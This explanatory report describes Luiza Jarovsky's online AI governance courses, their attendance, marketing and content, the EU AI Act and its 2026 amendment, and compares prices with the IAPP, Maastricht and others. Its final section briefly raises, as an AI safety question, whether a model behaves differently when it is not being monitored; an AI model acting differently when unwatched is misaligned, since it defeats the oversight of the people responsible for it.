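# Luiza Jarovsky's AI governance courses and bootcamps

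## The academy, its courses and the people who attend

Luiza Jarovsky is a lawyer who writes a newsletter on the legal and ethical problems of AI and teaches live online courses on the same subject. She sells the courses through the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy ("the academy"), a training company she co-founded. She aims to see AI "properly governed" and to keep humans at the centre of the rules, according to the newsletter's "About" text, which Newsletterly reproduced in 2026 (*Luiza's Newsletter*).

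The courses prepare people for AI governance work, which the IAPP's *AI Governance Center* defines roughly as making sure that an organisation develops and uses AI systems in line with the law and in ways its customers can trust. The IAPP (International Association of Privacy Professionals) is a membership body that trains and certifies people in privacy and AI governance. One of its credentials is the AIGP (Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional), which candidates earn by passing a 100-question exam, according to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional AIGP Training*, an entry in a US government course catalogue. Holders of an IAPP credential keep it by collecting continuing education (CPE) credits. The IAPP's *Industry Events* page directs them to a submission form for claiming credits for programs outside the IAPP.

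One of the academy's 2024 courses covered only the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law that imposes duties based on the risk an AI system poses. *FPF Training Program 2024* (2024), which outlines the Future of Privacy Forum's own course on the Act, describes it as the world's first comprehensive AI legislation. The Act applies in stages. According to data.europa.eu's *A deep dive into the EU AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots) began to apply on August 2, 2025. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the European Commission's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the providers of those models on August 2, 2026, including the power to demand technical documentation.

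### From Implement Privacy to the AI Governance Training

Few of Jarovsky's event pages give a year, so their dates are inferred from the books, legal disputes and weekdays she mentions in them. Most are probably right to within a month or two.

Jarovsky's company, Implement Privacy, took the academy's name sometime in spring 2024. In early 2024 she signed *AI Governance*, an invitation to a free online panel, as chief executive of Implement Privacy, and the notes to the podcast version, also titled *AI Governance*, sent listeners to the company's website for courses. Reletter, a directory of newsletters, still listed her as head of Implement Privacy that spring. By the last week of May she was using the academy's name to sign another invitation, *AI Assistants*, although its registration links still led to Implement Privacy's address. *Luiza's Podcast* is unreliable for dating the change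 because its notes now use the new name even for episodes from 2023.

The May invitation offered two four-week courses, which Jarovsky called bootcamps. Generative AI Legal Issues: Advanced Program was to start on June 3 and the EU AI Act Bootcamp on June 6. She scheduled the EU AI Act Bootcamp again for July, along with the 8th cohort of another course, Emerging Challenges in AI, Tech & Privacy. In *Meta's AI practices*, a newsletter edition from mid-June, she listed four weekly sessions for each course, on Tuesdays from July 16 to August 6 for the EU AI Act and on Wednesdays from July 17 to August 7 for the other. All were at 10 a.m. Pacific time, which is early evening in western Europe. She also released a recorded course each month, with a quiz and a certificate. The June course covered the Act's category of limited-risk systems.

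The four-week format lasted into the autumn, when Jarovsky's *Live session with Max Schrems* advertised October cohorts. For December 2024, her *Taming Silicon Valley & Governing AI* offered a three-week AI Governance Training, with 12 hours of teaching in eight live lessons, "already in its 15th cohort". The 16th cohort, in January, kept the same format, according to *AI in the Workplace*. *AI and Copyright Infringement* (Jarovsky, 2025), which included the invitation to her first live talk of the new year, gave the same hours and cohort number. By May 2025 the course had reached its 20th cohort and grown to 15 hours, still in eight lessons, according to her invitations to two talks that spring, *Privacy Challenges in the Age of AI, with Daniel Solove* and *AI Compliance Challenges*.

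The December course's 12 hours over eight lessons average 90 minutes a lesson, and the May 2025 course's 15 hours over eight lessons average a little over 112. May participants would have had a quarter more teaching if both totals count only the live lessons. Jarovsky does not break the totals down, so some of the extra three hours may have gone to something else. The spring invitations do not give a number of weeks. The December course lasted three weeks and had two or three lessons a week, compared with one a week in the July bootcamps.

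The 15th cohort started in December, the 16th in January and the 20th in May, which is five new cohorts in five months. The earlier numbering is harder to explain. In July 2024, "8th cohort" referred only to Emerging Challenges, and a course that Jarovsky first advertised in late 2024 can hardly have had fourteen earlier cohorts of its own. She may have continued the Emerging Challenges count, but that would require seven more cohorts between July and December, well above one a month. Counting all the bootcamps together fits a little better. Eight runs of Emerging Challenges, at least two of the EU AI Act Bootcamp and at least one of the generative AI program make at least eleven by July, and two or more in October bring the total to at least thirteen. This explanation is only inferred from the counts, as Jarovsky does not explain the numbering in any of these advertisements.

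The latest course hours and cohort numbers found are from May 2025. The AI Governance Training still had its own web page around September 2025, when a member of an online forum linked to it, but no cohort number or course format for 2026 has been found publicly.

### How many people have attended

The academy advertises a running total of attendees at its programs. Jarovsky put the total at more than 750 in the June 2024 newsletter and more than 900 in the autumn. It had passed 1,000 by December, when Jarovsky (2024), in *AI Companies*, invited readers to join the 16th cohort.

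Two later figures come from outside the academy's advertising. One is in *Luiza Jarovsky just endorsed IABIED. This is actually significant*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. IABIED stands for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and its publication dates the post to about September 2025. The other is in Jarovsky's biography in *Luiza's Newsletter*, a Reletter listing from June 2026.

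| Date | Reported participants | Newsletter subscribers | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 750+ | 26,500+ | Jarovsky, newsletter edition 108 |
| Autumn 2024 | 900+ | not given | Jarovsky, invitation to the Schrems talk |
| December 2024 | over 1,000 | 42,800+ | Jarovsky, newsletter edition 157 |
| About September 2025 | 1,300+ | 80,000+ | LessWrong post |
| June 2026 | 1,400+ | 92,000+ | Reletter, biography and newsletter description |

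All of these numbers go back to the academy, presumably including the one on LessWrong, whose author gives no source for it.

The reported total nearly doubled in two years, but the timing of the growth within those years is mostly guesswork. At face value, the total rose by about 250 in the second half of 2024, by about 300 over the next nine months and by about 100 over the nine months after that. If the academy rounds down to the nearest hundred, "1,300+" can mean up to 1,399 and "1,400+" up to 1,499, so the last rise could be anywhere from 1 to 199 people. The rise before it would be between 201 and 399. Growth therefore slowed even after allowing for rounding, though perhaps only slightly, provided that each figure was current when it appeared. That is doubtful for figures in a biography. Even in the advertisements, the number didn't change with every cohort, and Jarovsky used "over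 1,000" or "1,000+" for both the 15th and the 16th.

Jarovsky's advertisements give no class size, and the academy's published totals are not a reliable way to estimate one. Dividing a thousand participants by fifteen cohorts gives about 67 per class, but the participant total covers all the academy's programs, while the cohort number may count the runs of only one. The June 2024 figures, 750 participants and eight cohorts, give 94. This doesn't show that classes were bigger then, because the 750 participants were spread across all the programs, while the eight cohorts belonged to Emerging Challenges. It is also unclear whether someone who took two bootcamps counts once or twice. A buyer who wants to know how much time there will be for questions would have to ask.

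The EU's data.europa academy drew more than 1,300 sign-ups for a single webinar on the EU AI Act in July 2025, a record for its organisers, according to data.europa.eu. Signing up for one webinar is a much smaller commitment than taking a course of several weeks, however. The IAPP had sold its 10,000th AIGP training a month before Casovan, Brown and Ibeji met to discuss the new profession in *AI governance professionals*. Although trainings sold are not an exact count of people taught, Jarovsky's academy looks like a small provider next to the IAPP.

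### Who attends

Jarovsky addresses people who already work in law or related fields. The early 2024 panel was advertised as offering recommendations for "legal, compliance, policy, and privacy professionals", and later invitations were to talks on copyright, liability and data protection. She also tries to attract newcomers, and in December 2024 she offered discounts to students, NGO members and people changing careers.

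The LessWrong post gives the fullest outside description of the participants. Its author, a lawyer who works in AI governance and data protection, wrote that Jarovsky had trained people from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, among others. In a reply, the author added that the academy was "very, very popular" among lawyers and data protection officers in the technology industry. Data protection officers oversee how an organisation complies with privacy law. According to the author, most of them now do AI governance too, which would explain why privacy staff buy a course on AI law.

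The list of employers is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not show how many people came from each company, and one participant from each would make it true. It also does not show whether any of the five companies sent or paid for their staff, or whether the participants signed up on their own.

One LessWrong commenter, who had expected a conference, followed a post's link to the course page and found a long list of company logos, promises of credits and certifications, and a large block of customer testimonials. The commenter said it looked like "an online course trying to be sold to me". The poster replied that it was indeed an online course, and one of the most popular among privacy professionals, behind only the IAPP's. The poster works in the profession and is a reasonable witness to Jarovsky's reputation there, but the ranking is an impression, given without figures.

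The post's author also guesses that Jarovsky's readers are compliance lawyers who take AI safety to mean avoiding discrimination and give little thought to the risk of human extinction. This is a caricature, and it describes the newsletter's readers, who far outnumber the people in the courses. It does fit Jarovsky's own position, though. She recommended the Yudkowsky and Soares book as worth reading, but wrote that she disagrees, in general, with "catastrophic framings of AI risk".

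### How participants find the courses

Jarovsky does much of her recruiting through her newsletter. It had about 20,550 email subscribers in spring 2024, according to Reletter, and more than 41,000 when Sidestack listed it, probably in late 2024. Jarovsky counted more than 57,700 in spring 2025, and by June 2026 there were more than 92,000. From June 2024 to June 2026, the number of subscribers rose about three and a half times, while the reported number of course participants did not quite double. The ratio of participants to subscribers fell from nearly three per hundred to about one and a half. This suggests that most of the newer readers come for the newsletter alone, though the ratio is not a conversion rate, because participants need not subscribe.

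The mid-June 2024 edition is a good example of how Jarovsky sells the live courses, which she promoted in five places. She opened with a discount code that expired that Friday. She ended an item on how Meta trains AI on its users' posts with an invitation to the Emerging Challenges bootcamp, and a notice about the month's recorded course with an invitation to the EU AI Act Bootcamp. Further down, she listed ten job openings in AI governance, at Google, ByteDance and Disney among others, and suggested that readers train with the academy to get such a job. She closed with the dates of both bootcamps and a link to a separate weekly email about learning opportunities.

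Jarovsky's other channel for promoting her courses is her free live talks, though she was slower to use them this way. *Humans, Robots, and Vulnerability in the Age of AI*, her late 2023 invitation to a conversation with the law professor Ryan Calo, advertised her podcast and YouTube channel but no course. The early 2024 panel invitation had only a link to Implement Privacy under her signature. From late May 2024 on, the invitations end by advertising the next course. The invitation to her talk with the privacy activist Max Schrems advertised the October bootcamps; the one for Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, advertised the December training; and the one for Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, advertised the May 2025 cohort.

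Jarovsky also gains contacts through the talks. People had to fill in a form to take part in the early 2024 panel, and in return she promised to email them a recording. The session on AI assistants that May was open to everyone, and she offered to send further material afterwards to those who opted in. The invitations feature the guests' names, but Jarovsky presents the courses as her own teaching. In the June 2024 newsletter, she described the EU AI Act Bootcamp as "a live online program with me".

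## What the courses teach and how they relate to the AIGP credential

Public descriptions of the courses are short. In May 2024, Jarovsky recommended her two bootcamps to people interested in "AI legal and compliance challenges" and linked to a page for each. In her invitation to the 2025 Solove talk, she presents the AI Governance Training as a way to learn about the ethical and legal challenges of AI but lists no lesson titles. The linked course pages may have included full syllabuses, but none has turned up elsewhere for the EU AI Act Bootcamp, the Generative AI Legal Issues program or the AI Governance Training.

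The only detailed list of topics is for an earlier course, Jarovsky's four-week Privacy, Tech, and AI Bootcamp of January 31, 2024, which the IAPP included among its approved outside events. The topics were dark patterns that affect privacy (interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make), the cognitive biases behind them, privacy-enhancing design, the risks and harms of AI, its effects on privacy, dark patterns in AI, regulation, and privacy advocacy.

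This was a privacy course with some AI content. One item covers law, and the EU AI Act is not named. Jarovsky probably renamed the course Emerging Challenges in AI, Tech & Privacy by the summer. The January description mentions tools for "emerging challenges" in the same three fields, and the course ran monthly, so it would have reached about its eighth cohort in July. The IAPP also listed an eight-week advanced version from February 12, described only as covering foundations, main approaches and regulatory background.

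Among the later courses, the only lesson whose subject is known is the recorded course of June 2024, which covers limited-risk systems. By June 2026 the main course had become the Advanced AI Governance Training, according to Stackforce's *Luiza Jarovsky, PhD*, a profile on a recruitment site. It is unclear whether Jarovsky changed the content along with the name.

### What a course on the EU AI Act has to cover

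The law determines much of what an EU AI Act course covers. The appliedAI Institute's introductory online course, *AI Act for starters*, teaches participants to sort AI systems into four risk categories, identify the duties that go with each, and tell providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. CITI Program's *EU AI Act* also covers the duties of importers and distributors.

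At the top of the scale are practices that nobody may use. The 2024 text has eight:

- manipulating people in harmful ways
- exploiting their age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from profiling alone
- scraping facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
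- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

High-risk systems are legal but are subject to the heaviest duties. The category covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts (Annex I of the Act), and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply to what teachers of the Act usually call limited-risk systems. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. General-purpose models have their own chapter, which requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce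 large-scale risks. The appliedAI Institute teaches the difference between a general-purpose model and a general-purpose system, which matters because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on duties of its own.

Employers who buy training tend to cite Article 4, on AI literacy. In its 2024 wording, providers and deployers must ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operate AI for them know enough about AI. The duty applies whatever the AI system's risk category. The article prescribes no course, exam or number of hours, so no certificate can prove compliance. Training records may still help, because a columnist for the IAPP in Canada, who taught the AIGP course after the IAPP's 2025 symposium there, expects privacy commissioners to ask how a company trained its staff when something goes wrong. For the same reason, a company that sends its privacy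 lawyer to Jarovsky's training still needs to train the people who use AI every day.

### An example: screening job applicants

If a French retailer buys software that scores job applications and shows its recruiters the best fifty, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer would take on the provider's duties if it sold the tool under its own name or substantially modified it.

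The next step is to check the list of prohibited practices, which does not include scoring applications. But if the software also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, the retailer could not lawfully use that feature, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend the workplace ban on emotion recognition to recruitment.

Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is presumably high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

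The software company then has to do most of the work. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements, and register the system in an EU database. For a hiring tool, the company can carry out the assessment itself.

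The retailer has fewer duties. It must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to overrule the tool, monitor how the tool performs, and keep the logs the retailer controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of how the score affected the decision. If employees apply for promotion through the same software, the retailer must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

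The example also raises the limits that EU data protection law sets on fully automated decisions, because the applicant in fifty-first place never reaches a human being. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act*, a December 2024 training, includes that connection in its learning objectives, along with the fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how a system could harm people's rights. A public authority would need one before using the tool, but a private retailer generally would not.

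### What the 2026 amendment changed

The retailer's high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

| Part of the Act | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date after the amendment |
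|---|---|---|
| Original eight prohibitions | February 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2, 2025 | not delayed |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 | not delayed, according to Sharma and Benjamin |
| High-risk uses (Annex III), including hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
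| Ban on "nudification" apps | none | December 2, 2026 |

The last row is a new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or fake nude images of people. The European Commission announced the start of the ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026), so a course that still teaches only eight prohibited practices is incomplete.

In *EU AI ACT*, an advertisement for their own session on the law, Sharma and Benjamin complain that most professionals heard only that the EU had delayed the Act. They write that legal teams think they have until 2027, although the literacy and transparency duties already apply and regulators can already enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They are right on the main point, since the postponement covers only the high-risk rules.

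Article 4's literacy duty can change even if its start date does not. In its November 2025 omnibus, the Commission proposed lifting the duty from companies and having the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. Sharma and Benjamin still present literacy as binding law, but they discuss its timing, not its wording. An employer who justifies a training budget with Article 4 should quote the amended text rather than a slide from 2024.

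The timetable is the most clearly outdated part of the 2024 EU AI Act Bootcamp. The rules for hiring tools were due to apply in August 2026 but have since been delayed by sixteen months. The first advertised cohort started on June 6, 2024, five weeks before the EU published the final Act, so those participants had to update their notes almost at once. The steps in the hiring example hold up much better. The delay could also leave more old tools outside the rules, because under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market at the start date was covered only if its design later changed significantly.

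In the opinion piece *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, Bartoletti (2026) urges companies to use the extra time to build governance that outlasts shifting deadlines. By the same standard, course participants who learned how to classify a system under the Act got more lasting value than those who learned its deadlines.

### The AIGP and the published course topics

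The AIGP covers more than one law. According to the IAPP's *Why you should take Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional training*, the preparatory course gives an overview of AI technology, a survey of current law and strategies for managing risk. CISA's entry and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI Governance Professional training (IAPP Certification)* describe it in nearly the same words. Both evidently adapt the IAPP's text, so neither is an independent assessment.

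The AIGP exam has 100 questions, including multiple-choice and case-study questions, and covers four areas, according to OpenCourser's *AI Governance Professional AIGP Certification Masterclass*, a listing for a preparation course. In the 2025 version of the IAPP's "body of knowledge", the official outline of what candidates have to know, those areas are the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, the governance of AI development, and the governance of its deployment and use. In 2025 the IAPP charged $799 for the exam, or $649 for members. Holders had to earn 20 CPE credits every two years to keep the credential, and non-members also paid a maintenance fee. The IAPP may have changed these terms since.

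| AIGP area (2025) | Closest published academy topics | Areas without a published match |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | AI risks and harms | How AI technology works; roles and policies inside an organisation |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | EU AI Act; generative AI legal issues; AI and privacy | Technical standards and risk management frameworks |
| Governing AI development | Privacy-enhancing design, in part | Choosing data, testing, documenting and releasing a system |
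| Governing AI deployment and use | Deployers' duties, as part of the EU AI Act | Selecting a system, auditing it and retiring it |

Most of the academy's topics fall in the second row. The 2024 bootcamps probably prepared participants well for questions on European law, but much less well for questions on how a team tests a model before release. The training company NobleProg lists the AI life cycle and AI auditing among the learning outcomes of its AIGP course, and neither is among the academy's published topics. The academy also covers dark patterns and privacy advocacy, which have no obvious place in the AIGP outline.

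This comparison is based mostly on course titles and a topic list from January 2024. Jarovsky may well have covered some of the missing areas in the AI Governance Training, which has a broader title than the bootcamps and more hours than the exam's legal questions would need.

### Exam preparation, CPE credits and certificates

Advertisements for AI governance courses often mention the AIGP, CPE credits and certificates close together, though they serve different purposes. Maven's *AIGP Cert Prep + Agentic AI Governance Mastery* prepares students for the AIGP exam. It has 14 live sessions, includes the AIGP body of knowledge in the first week's materials, and offers office hours for questions about exam strategy. Jarovsky's course notices from May 2024 to spring 2025 describe no exam preparation and do not mention the AIGP.

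CPE credits are for people who have already passed the AIGP exam, and they are fairly easy to earn. The IAPP's 2025 AI governance conference in North America was worth 10 credits, half the two-year requirement, according to IAPP's *2025 continuing education*. The recording of a web conference can also count, as IAPP's *EU AI Act compliance* (2024) shows.

The academy's connection to the IAPP is through these CPE credits. The IAPP approved both of Jarovsky's early 2024 bootcamps for them. It did not list the EU AI Act Bootcamp, the generative AI program or the AI Governance Training, but participants in unlisted events can submit their own claims. If the IAPP credits one hour of teaching as one CPE, the 15-hour course of May 2025 would cover three quarters of a credential holder's requirement. The credits are useful to a privacy lawyer with an IAPP credential, but someone without one cannot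 use them yet, and they do not count toward passing the AIGP exam.

A certificate of completion comes from the course provider. The academy offered one with its recorded course in June 2024. The "certifications" that the LessWrong commenter saw promised on the course page may also have been certificates of completion. Some people use "certification" for any certificate, while others use it only for a credential with an independent exam.

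Some providers test participants before awarding a credential. ECI, which sells compliance training, requires 75% on a 40-question test and tells buyers that its credential differs from the AIGP. It allows unlimited attempts, so participants can pass through persistence as much as knowledge. Jarovsky's June 2024 notice gives no pass mark for the quiz in the academy's recorded course.

For an employer, the AIGP is the strongest of these signals because the candidate has passed a standard exam, regardless of who taught the preparatory course. CPE credits show that a credential holder has kept up with the field. A certificate from the academy shows that the person is interested in AI law and has at least finished a course. An employer who wants to know more could ask the applicant to work through a case like the retailer's.

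### Evidence of results

In autumn 2024, Jarovsky invited prospective participants to read testimonials. These can show that some customers were satisfied, but the seller chooses which to publish. There are no public test scores, AIGP pass rates or follow-up surveys for the academy's participants. There is also no public count of how many found work in AI governance, although Jarovsky advertised the courses next to job openings in June 2024.

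A pass rate would be useful but hard to interpret, because many participants already work in law or privacy and might pass the AIGP exam without the course. Buyers would learn more from comparing scores on similar tests given before the first lesson and after the last. The academy already writes quizzes, so it could run both tests with little extra work.

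## What the courses cost and how they compare with other training

### Fees, discounts and refunds

No public fee, group rate or refund terms have turned up for any of Jarovsky's courses. Her invitations include starting dates and registration links but no prices.

Jarovsky offered a short-lived discount code in the June 2024 newsletter and discounts for students, NGO members and career changers that December. Without a base price, it is hard to tell from these what participants paid.

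Refund terms can vary even within one provider, so they are worth asking about before registering. In late 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum refunded cancellations up to three days before a session, minus a processing fee, and moved anyone who cancelled later to another session. For its May 2025 session on the EU AI Act, the deadline was seven days, according to its *FPF Training*, and groups of three or more could ask for a lower rate. Those sessions lasted two hours, but Jarovsky's courses run for weeks, so a buyer would also want to know whether someone who drops out halfway gets a partial refund.

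### The newsletter and the free talks

Jarovsky also sells a paid tier of her newsletter. Sidestack listed it at $12 a month or $115 a year in the undated entry that probably comes from late 2024. Paying subscribers received two editions a week instead of one. The extra edition, called the "AI Governance Professional Edition", contained her analyses of compliance and regulation. Its name resembles that of the IAPP's credential, but the listed benefits did not include exam preparation. According to Reletter, the newsletter still had paid posts in June 2026, though the price may have changed.

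The same Sidestack entry lists "100+" paid subscribers, out of more than 41,000. A hundred people on the annual plan would bring in $11,500 a year before fees. If "100+" can mean up to 999, the maximum would be about $115,000.

The courses probably earned more than the newsletter's paid tier, although their fee is unknown. Jarovsky reported roughly 250 new participants in the second half of 2024, when the paid tier would have brought in between $5,750 and about $57,400. To match that, the average participant would have had to pay between $23 and about $230, and live professional training rarely costs less. The estimate is rough because the participant total may include people who bought only a recorded course.

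Jarovsky gains an audience and contact details from the free talks, and the guests have their own reasons to take part. Solove came to discuss his new book, *On Privacy and Technology*, and Marcus's talk shared its title with his book on Silicon Valley. For her first talk of 2025, Jarovsky invited Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, to discuss the copyright lawsuits against AI companies.

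### What other providers charge

The IAPP's AIGP training is the obvious comparison because it is also live, online and popular with privacy lawyers. It has four sessions of three and a half hours each. In late November 2026, a place cost $1,545 for members and $1,745 for non-members, according to the IAPP's *Live Online Training*. The member price was the same in December 2025, according to the IAPP's *Live Online Privacy and AI Governance Training*. The IAPP's European data protection course is just as long but costs $250 less, which makes the AI governance course about a fifth more expensive.

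The IAPP also teaches the course in person. At its European AI governance conference in June 2026, the two-day version cost €1,395 for members and €1,595 for non-members, according to the IAPP's *AI Governance Global Europe 2026*. The exam cost €400 on its own or €100 when added to the training.

Maastricht University's *AI Trust and Privacy Compliance Officer* is a five-day course at the law faculty on how the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, work together. The university charged €2,590 for the June 2026 session, which filled up, and scheduled another for November 30 to December 4. Students work through real cases and can take an optional exam for a professional certificate. The course is for people who already know privacy law, and the university strongly recommends getting a data protection officer certification first.

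Some providers offer much shorter courses. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, teaches the EU AI Act in one afternoon in Amsterdam for €495 including VAT, but has not set the next date (ALLAI's *AI Act Crash Course*). Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, charged $250 plus tax, presumably in Canadian dollars, for a two-and-a-half-hour online session in April 2026 (Mila's *Navigating AI Governance*). The Future of Privacy Forum offers a two-hour session on the Act with CPE credits and a digital badge. The listing doesn't include the fee, but the Forum's other sessions in autumn 2024 cost between $195 and $375. CITI Program licenses the Forum's course and sells it to whole organisations, from $675 a year per site for governments and non-profits, which could be very cheap per person for an employer with many staff to train.

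ML4Good, a non-profit that prepares people to work on AI safety, charges nothing. Its first governance bootcamp was a ten-day residential course in France in July 2025.

| Provider and course | Live teaching | Latest public price | Price per live hour | Assessment and credential | Intended student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The academy, AI Governance Training | 15 hours online, 8 lessons (May 2025) | none | unknown | credits and certifications advertised, details unknown | legal, privacy and compliance staff |
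| IAPP, AIGP training | 14 hours online, 4 sessions | $1,545 members, $1,745 others (December 2026) | $110 or $125 | quizzes in class; separate AIGP exam | people who manage AI risk, exam candidates |
| Maastricht University, AI and privacy | 5 days in person | €2,590 (June 2026) | hours not public; €518 a day | optional exam for a university certificate | data protection officers, lawyers and IT staff with privacy training |
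| Future of Privacy Forum, EU AI Act | 2 hours online | not public; other sessions $195–$375 (2024) | $98–$188 for the other sessions | CPE credits and a badge | privacy and compliance staff |
| ALLAI, AI Act Crash Course | 4 hours in Amsterdam | €495 with VAT (no date set) | €124 | none listed | managers, lawyers, developers, regulators |
| Mila, AI governance session | 2.5 hours online | $250 plus tax (April 2026) | $100 | none listed | organisations setting up AI governance |
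| ML4Good, governance bootcamp | 10 days residential | free (July 2025) | free | competitive entry; no exam listed | people who want to work on AI safety |

### What the price per hour leaves out

ALLAI, Mila and the IAPP, at its member rate, charge similar hourly prices. ALLAI's afternoon course costs about €102 an hour, excluding 21% Dutch VAT. Among these three, the higher fees mostly reflect longer courses. A buyer could compare a quote from the academy with the IAPP's member rate, at which 15 hours would cost about $1,655, though Jarovsky's actual fee could be well above or below that.

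The exam fee changes the IAPP's cost per live hour the most. A member who took the live course in December 2025 and then the exam, at that year's price of $649, paid $2,194, or $157 per live hour. The IAPP advises candidates to study for at least 30 hours, more than twice the length of the course, and warns that the training does not guarantee a pass (IAPP's *AI Governance Professional*).

Members save $200 on the course and, at 2025 prices, another $150 on the exam, so joining just for the discounts saves money only if membership costs less than $350. Buyers of the live online course can watch the recordings for six months, which is very useful to a lawyer who may have to miss a session for a client.

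Travel and lost work can cost more than the fee for an in-person course. Someone who goes to Maastricht needs a hotel and loses a week of work, and for a senior lawyer that week may be worth more than the €2,590 fee.

Comparing only price and length ignores the difference between a class of 20 and a webinar with 300 people. Class size is harder to allow for because, of the providers in the table, only ML4Good has a published figure. Carolina Oliveira, who worked there at the time, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a bootcamp takes about 20 people, with at least one teacher and usually two to four assistants. She put the average cost of a bootcamp at about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. The IAPP charges about the same for its in-person course, but ML4Good's funders pay for its participants.

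### One well-known teacher or an institution

The best argument for a course like Jarovsky's is that she can keep it current. She follows AI law every week for her newsletter. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply, a teacher in her position could have rewritten the next lesson that evening. An institution with a fixed syllabus and an exam has more material to change and more people to consult.

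A lawyer's LessWrong post, *AI Safety Policy Needs to Train Legal Practitioners* (2026), illustrates the problem with a fixed syllabus. When the author was studying law in London, a practising barrister filled in for the regular teacher and taught from his own cases, using the handbook he relied on in court. The regular teacher was horrified, and the barrister was reprimanded because none of it would be in the exam, though nobody said he had the law wrong.

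Jarovsky's newsletter can also supply current material, and its paid tier cost $115 a year when Sidestack listed it. The live course adds a sequence of lessons and the chance to ask her questions. If the class is small enough, a lawyer unsure whether an unusual product counts as high-risk could get an immediate answer from someone who has followed the Act since before it became law.

Other providers also have teachers with this kind of expertise. One of ALLAI's lecturers, Miguel Valle del Olmo, negotiated the Act for Spain during its presidency of the Council of the EU. The IAPP's faculty includes Oliver Patel, who runs AI governance at the drug company AstraZeneca. Buyers who choose an institution may therefore get a well-informed teacher, although they may not know in advance who it will be.

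The institutions' main advantages are a set syllabus and independent assessment. An IAPP candidate can read the exam outline before paying and learn the same material from any official IAPP training partner. Maastricht University has its own exam, and its entry advice means teachers do not need to start with the basics of privacy law.

Employers are also more likely to recognise these names. The AIGP training appears in US and Australian government catalogues, and the LessWrong author calls the AIGP one of the best-known certifications in the field but criticises what it leaves out. An employer who has never heard of Jarovsky has little besides her certificate to judge the training by.

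A job applicant with no credential and a limited budget would probably do better with training from the IAPP or Maastricht University. Jarovsky's course makes more sense for someone who already has the AIGP, or doesn't need it, and wants to discuss new legal problems with a specialist. Participants in her course can also take the AIGP exam later, after studying the technical topics separately.

Competition among the credentials is growing. Maundrill (2026) reported in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* that ISACA, which trains and certifies IT auditors and security staff, plans to launch an AI governance certification in early 2027 and was already taking applications for a trial version in October. ISACA already offers credentials in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk. In its 2025 poll of more than 3,000 professionals, 32% said their organisation gave no employees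 any AI training. ISACA has an interest in publicising that figure, but it suggests that many potential buyers remain.

The new certification is a more direct threat to the IAPP than to Jarovsky, whose participants are mostly lawyers and privacy staff. It could still affect her if employers start asking for the same credential from their legal, audit and security teams. A lawyer with a fixed training budget might then pay for the certification exam first and have nothing left for a course without an exam.

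### Compliance training and AI safety policy

ML4Good differs from the other providers in purpose as well as price. It prepares people to work on reducing severe risks from AI, including through laws that do not exist yet, while Jarovsky, the IAPP, Maastricht University and the others mainly teach people to apply existing rules inside organisations.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' complaints. Someone trained in compliance would ask whether the bank is a provider or a deployer, which risk category the system belongs in and what the bank has to tell its customers. Someone from an ML4Good bootcamp might ask whether anyone can predict how the underlying model will behave when it isn't being monitored, and what its developer should have to prove before releasing it. The bank needs answers to the compliance questions before it can lawfully launch the agent, while the bootcamp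 graduate's questions matter more to a legislator or to anyone worried about what much more capable models could do.

Compliance courses are generally open to anyone who pays, though prior knowledge is sometimes recommended. Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good receives 130 to 150 applications for a typical bootcamp, interviews about 40 people and accepts about 20. The interviewers care more about motivation and plans than about technical background, because the aim is to get people to work on AI safety full-time. Participants also agree to do 10 to 20 hours of preparation and to complete surveys afterwards, which ML4Good uses to measure its impact.

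About 40% of the governance curriculum was to come from ML4Good's technical bootcamps. Oliveira, speaking while her colleagues were still writing the curriculum, expected the rest to include the history of the EU AI Act, other governments' approaches, and workshops on talking to lawmakers and the public. Graduates might be well prepared for think tank jobs but unable to complete a conformity assessment.

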